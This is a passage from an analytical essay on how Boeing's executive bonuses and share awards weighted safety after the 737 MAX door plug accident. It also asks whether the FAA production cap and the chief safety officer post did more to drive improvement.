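The 60 percent weight applied only to the business that makes airliners. Executives who worked across the company received the average of its three businesses' scores, so operational measures made up about 37 percent of theirs. Some of the 2024 measures were close to the cause of the door plug accident, such as rework and "traveled work" (jobs that workers finish after a plane has moved past the station where they should have done them). Others were less closely related, such as the employee injury rate, the kind of measure that had misled Transocean's directors. Another of these was the delivery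 of MAX aircraft built before 2023, which reduced the backlog of planes needing repairs but also brought in cash.

Boeing's *2025 Investor Update* (2025) reports that for 2024 the airliner and defence businesses scored zero and the services business scored 56 percent. The outgoing chief executive, David Calhoun, received no bonus. If Boeing simply applied the weights, a total of zero means that the airliner business also scored zero on safety and quality, but the update does not give separate scores.

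In 2025 Boeing replaced the separate scores with one for the whole company, to unite its workforce behind the same goals. Boeing argues that the financial measures also depend on safety and quality, because rework and late deliveries cost money. That is true of faults that affect the same year's accounts, but a fault that shows up five years later doesn't reduce this year's bonus.

Under the new formula, little of an executive's pay depends on the operations score. Stephanie Pope, who runs Commercial Airplanes, had a target bonus of $2 million in 2025 and total target pay of $13.2 million. About $400,000, or 3 percent of her total target pay, depended on the whole operations score. Under the 2024 weights it would have been $1.2 million, or 9 percent. The directors can also cut an individual's bonus to zero for poor performance on safety, but they gave every top executive the standard rating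 for 2025. The company score was 131 percent, and Ortberg received a bonus of $3.9 million. The directors set the operations score by judgement, without fixed weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the payout rewarded safety.

Boeing's share awards carried larger penalties. After the accident, the directors cut executives' 2024 awards by about 22 percent to match the fall in the share price. Calhoun's award fell from $17 million to $13.25 million. The directors also made just over half of each award depend on two safety tasks. Boeing had to survey employees on its safety culture and set limits beyond which a plane could not move down the production line without a risk assessment. Executives would lose a quarter of those shares if Boeing finished a year late, and all of them if it finished any later. Such deadlines are easy to check, but executives can meet them without making any aircraft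 safer. Boeing's descriptions of its 2025 and 2026 awards include no similar condition.

The performance shares granted in 2023 paid nothing because Boeing generated too little cash over the following three years. The company blamed a strike, losses on fixed-price contracts and the slowdown after the door plug accident. As at Transocean, executives lost money through their shares only after a public failure.

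### Bonuses or the production cap

By early 2026, Boeing reported that it had reduced rework across its airliner programmes by 60 percent. It also reported that, since March 2024, traveled work on 737s leaving the factory had fallen by 75 percent and defects in 737 fuselages from the supplier Spirit AeroSystems had fallen by 45 percent. The FAA also let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates itself. This is better evidence of improvement than Boeing's own figures because the regulator made the decision.

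The new bonuses were only one possible cause. In January 2024 the FAA capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, and it did not raise the limit to 42 until October 2025. Boeing and the FAA agreed on six indicators, including rework, traveled work and workers' proficiency, to judge when the factory was ready to go faster. At an assumed price of $50 million each, four more aircraft a month, or 48 a year, would add $2.4 billion in annual sales, so Boeing had a strong reason to improve the indicators regardless of how it calculated executives' bonuses.

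The cap did not limit output directly at first. Boeing delivered 348 airliners of all types in 2024, or 29 a month (Boeing, 2025). A strike stopped several production lines that autumn, including the 737's. Slower production gives workers more time to finish each job in the right place, so some of the improvement could disappear as output rises. Deliveries rose to 600 in 2025, which makes that year's figures more encouraging.

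The timing suggests that the cap mattered more than the bonus. In 2025, Boeing cut the weight of operations in its airliner business's bonus formula from 60 to 20 percent but still reported progress, while the FAA continued to control the production rate. This evidence is inconclusive because Boeing used the same six indicators in the 2025 bonus and had also changed its chief executive and its training. Its defence factories would be a useful comparison because they had the bonuses without the cap, but Boeing's published improvements mostly concern airliners.

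### Ineffective, or too new and too far away?

Three years is a short time to change how a company with well over 100,000 employees works, and one accident is weak evidence about a post that also covers design, certification and aircraft already in service. Boeing had deliberately separated the safety office from day-to-day operations (Boeing, 2022). Delaney could not have known about every panel that workers opened in Renton, and Boeing might have had more failures without him.

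But Boeing's safety system was older than his post. The company had promised the FAA in 2015 to introduce one for its airliner business, and the FAA accepted it in 2020. The faults in removing parts were also frequent enough to count, so people could judge whether the safety office was dealing with them without waiting for an accident. The office's distance from the factory explains the failure more than it excuses it, because Boeing chose that arrangement. After its own disaster, BP had put safety specialists inside its operating units but had them report to a boss outside those units.

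The chief safety officer post therefore seems to have been ineffective in the factory before 2024. Its effect on design is harder to judge. The officer has since gained a more direct line to the chief executive. As with risk officers in banks, the officer's power matters more than the title. Neither Delaney nor Ruhmann is publicly known to have stopped a delivery, a production line or a design.

Boeing's safety office has become more involved in checking production. Boeing (2024) reported that an internal audit team from the airliner business now answered to the safety officer, and in 2025 the safety office and the airliner business together carried out 59 assessments of how Boeing designs and builds its planes. Boeing also introduced random audits of documented part removals. Those audits can show whether workers complete the paperwork properly, but the door plug's removal had no paperwork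 to audit. To find a similar case, inspectors would have to start with the aircraft and look for work that nobody recorded.
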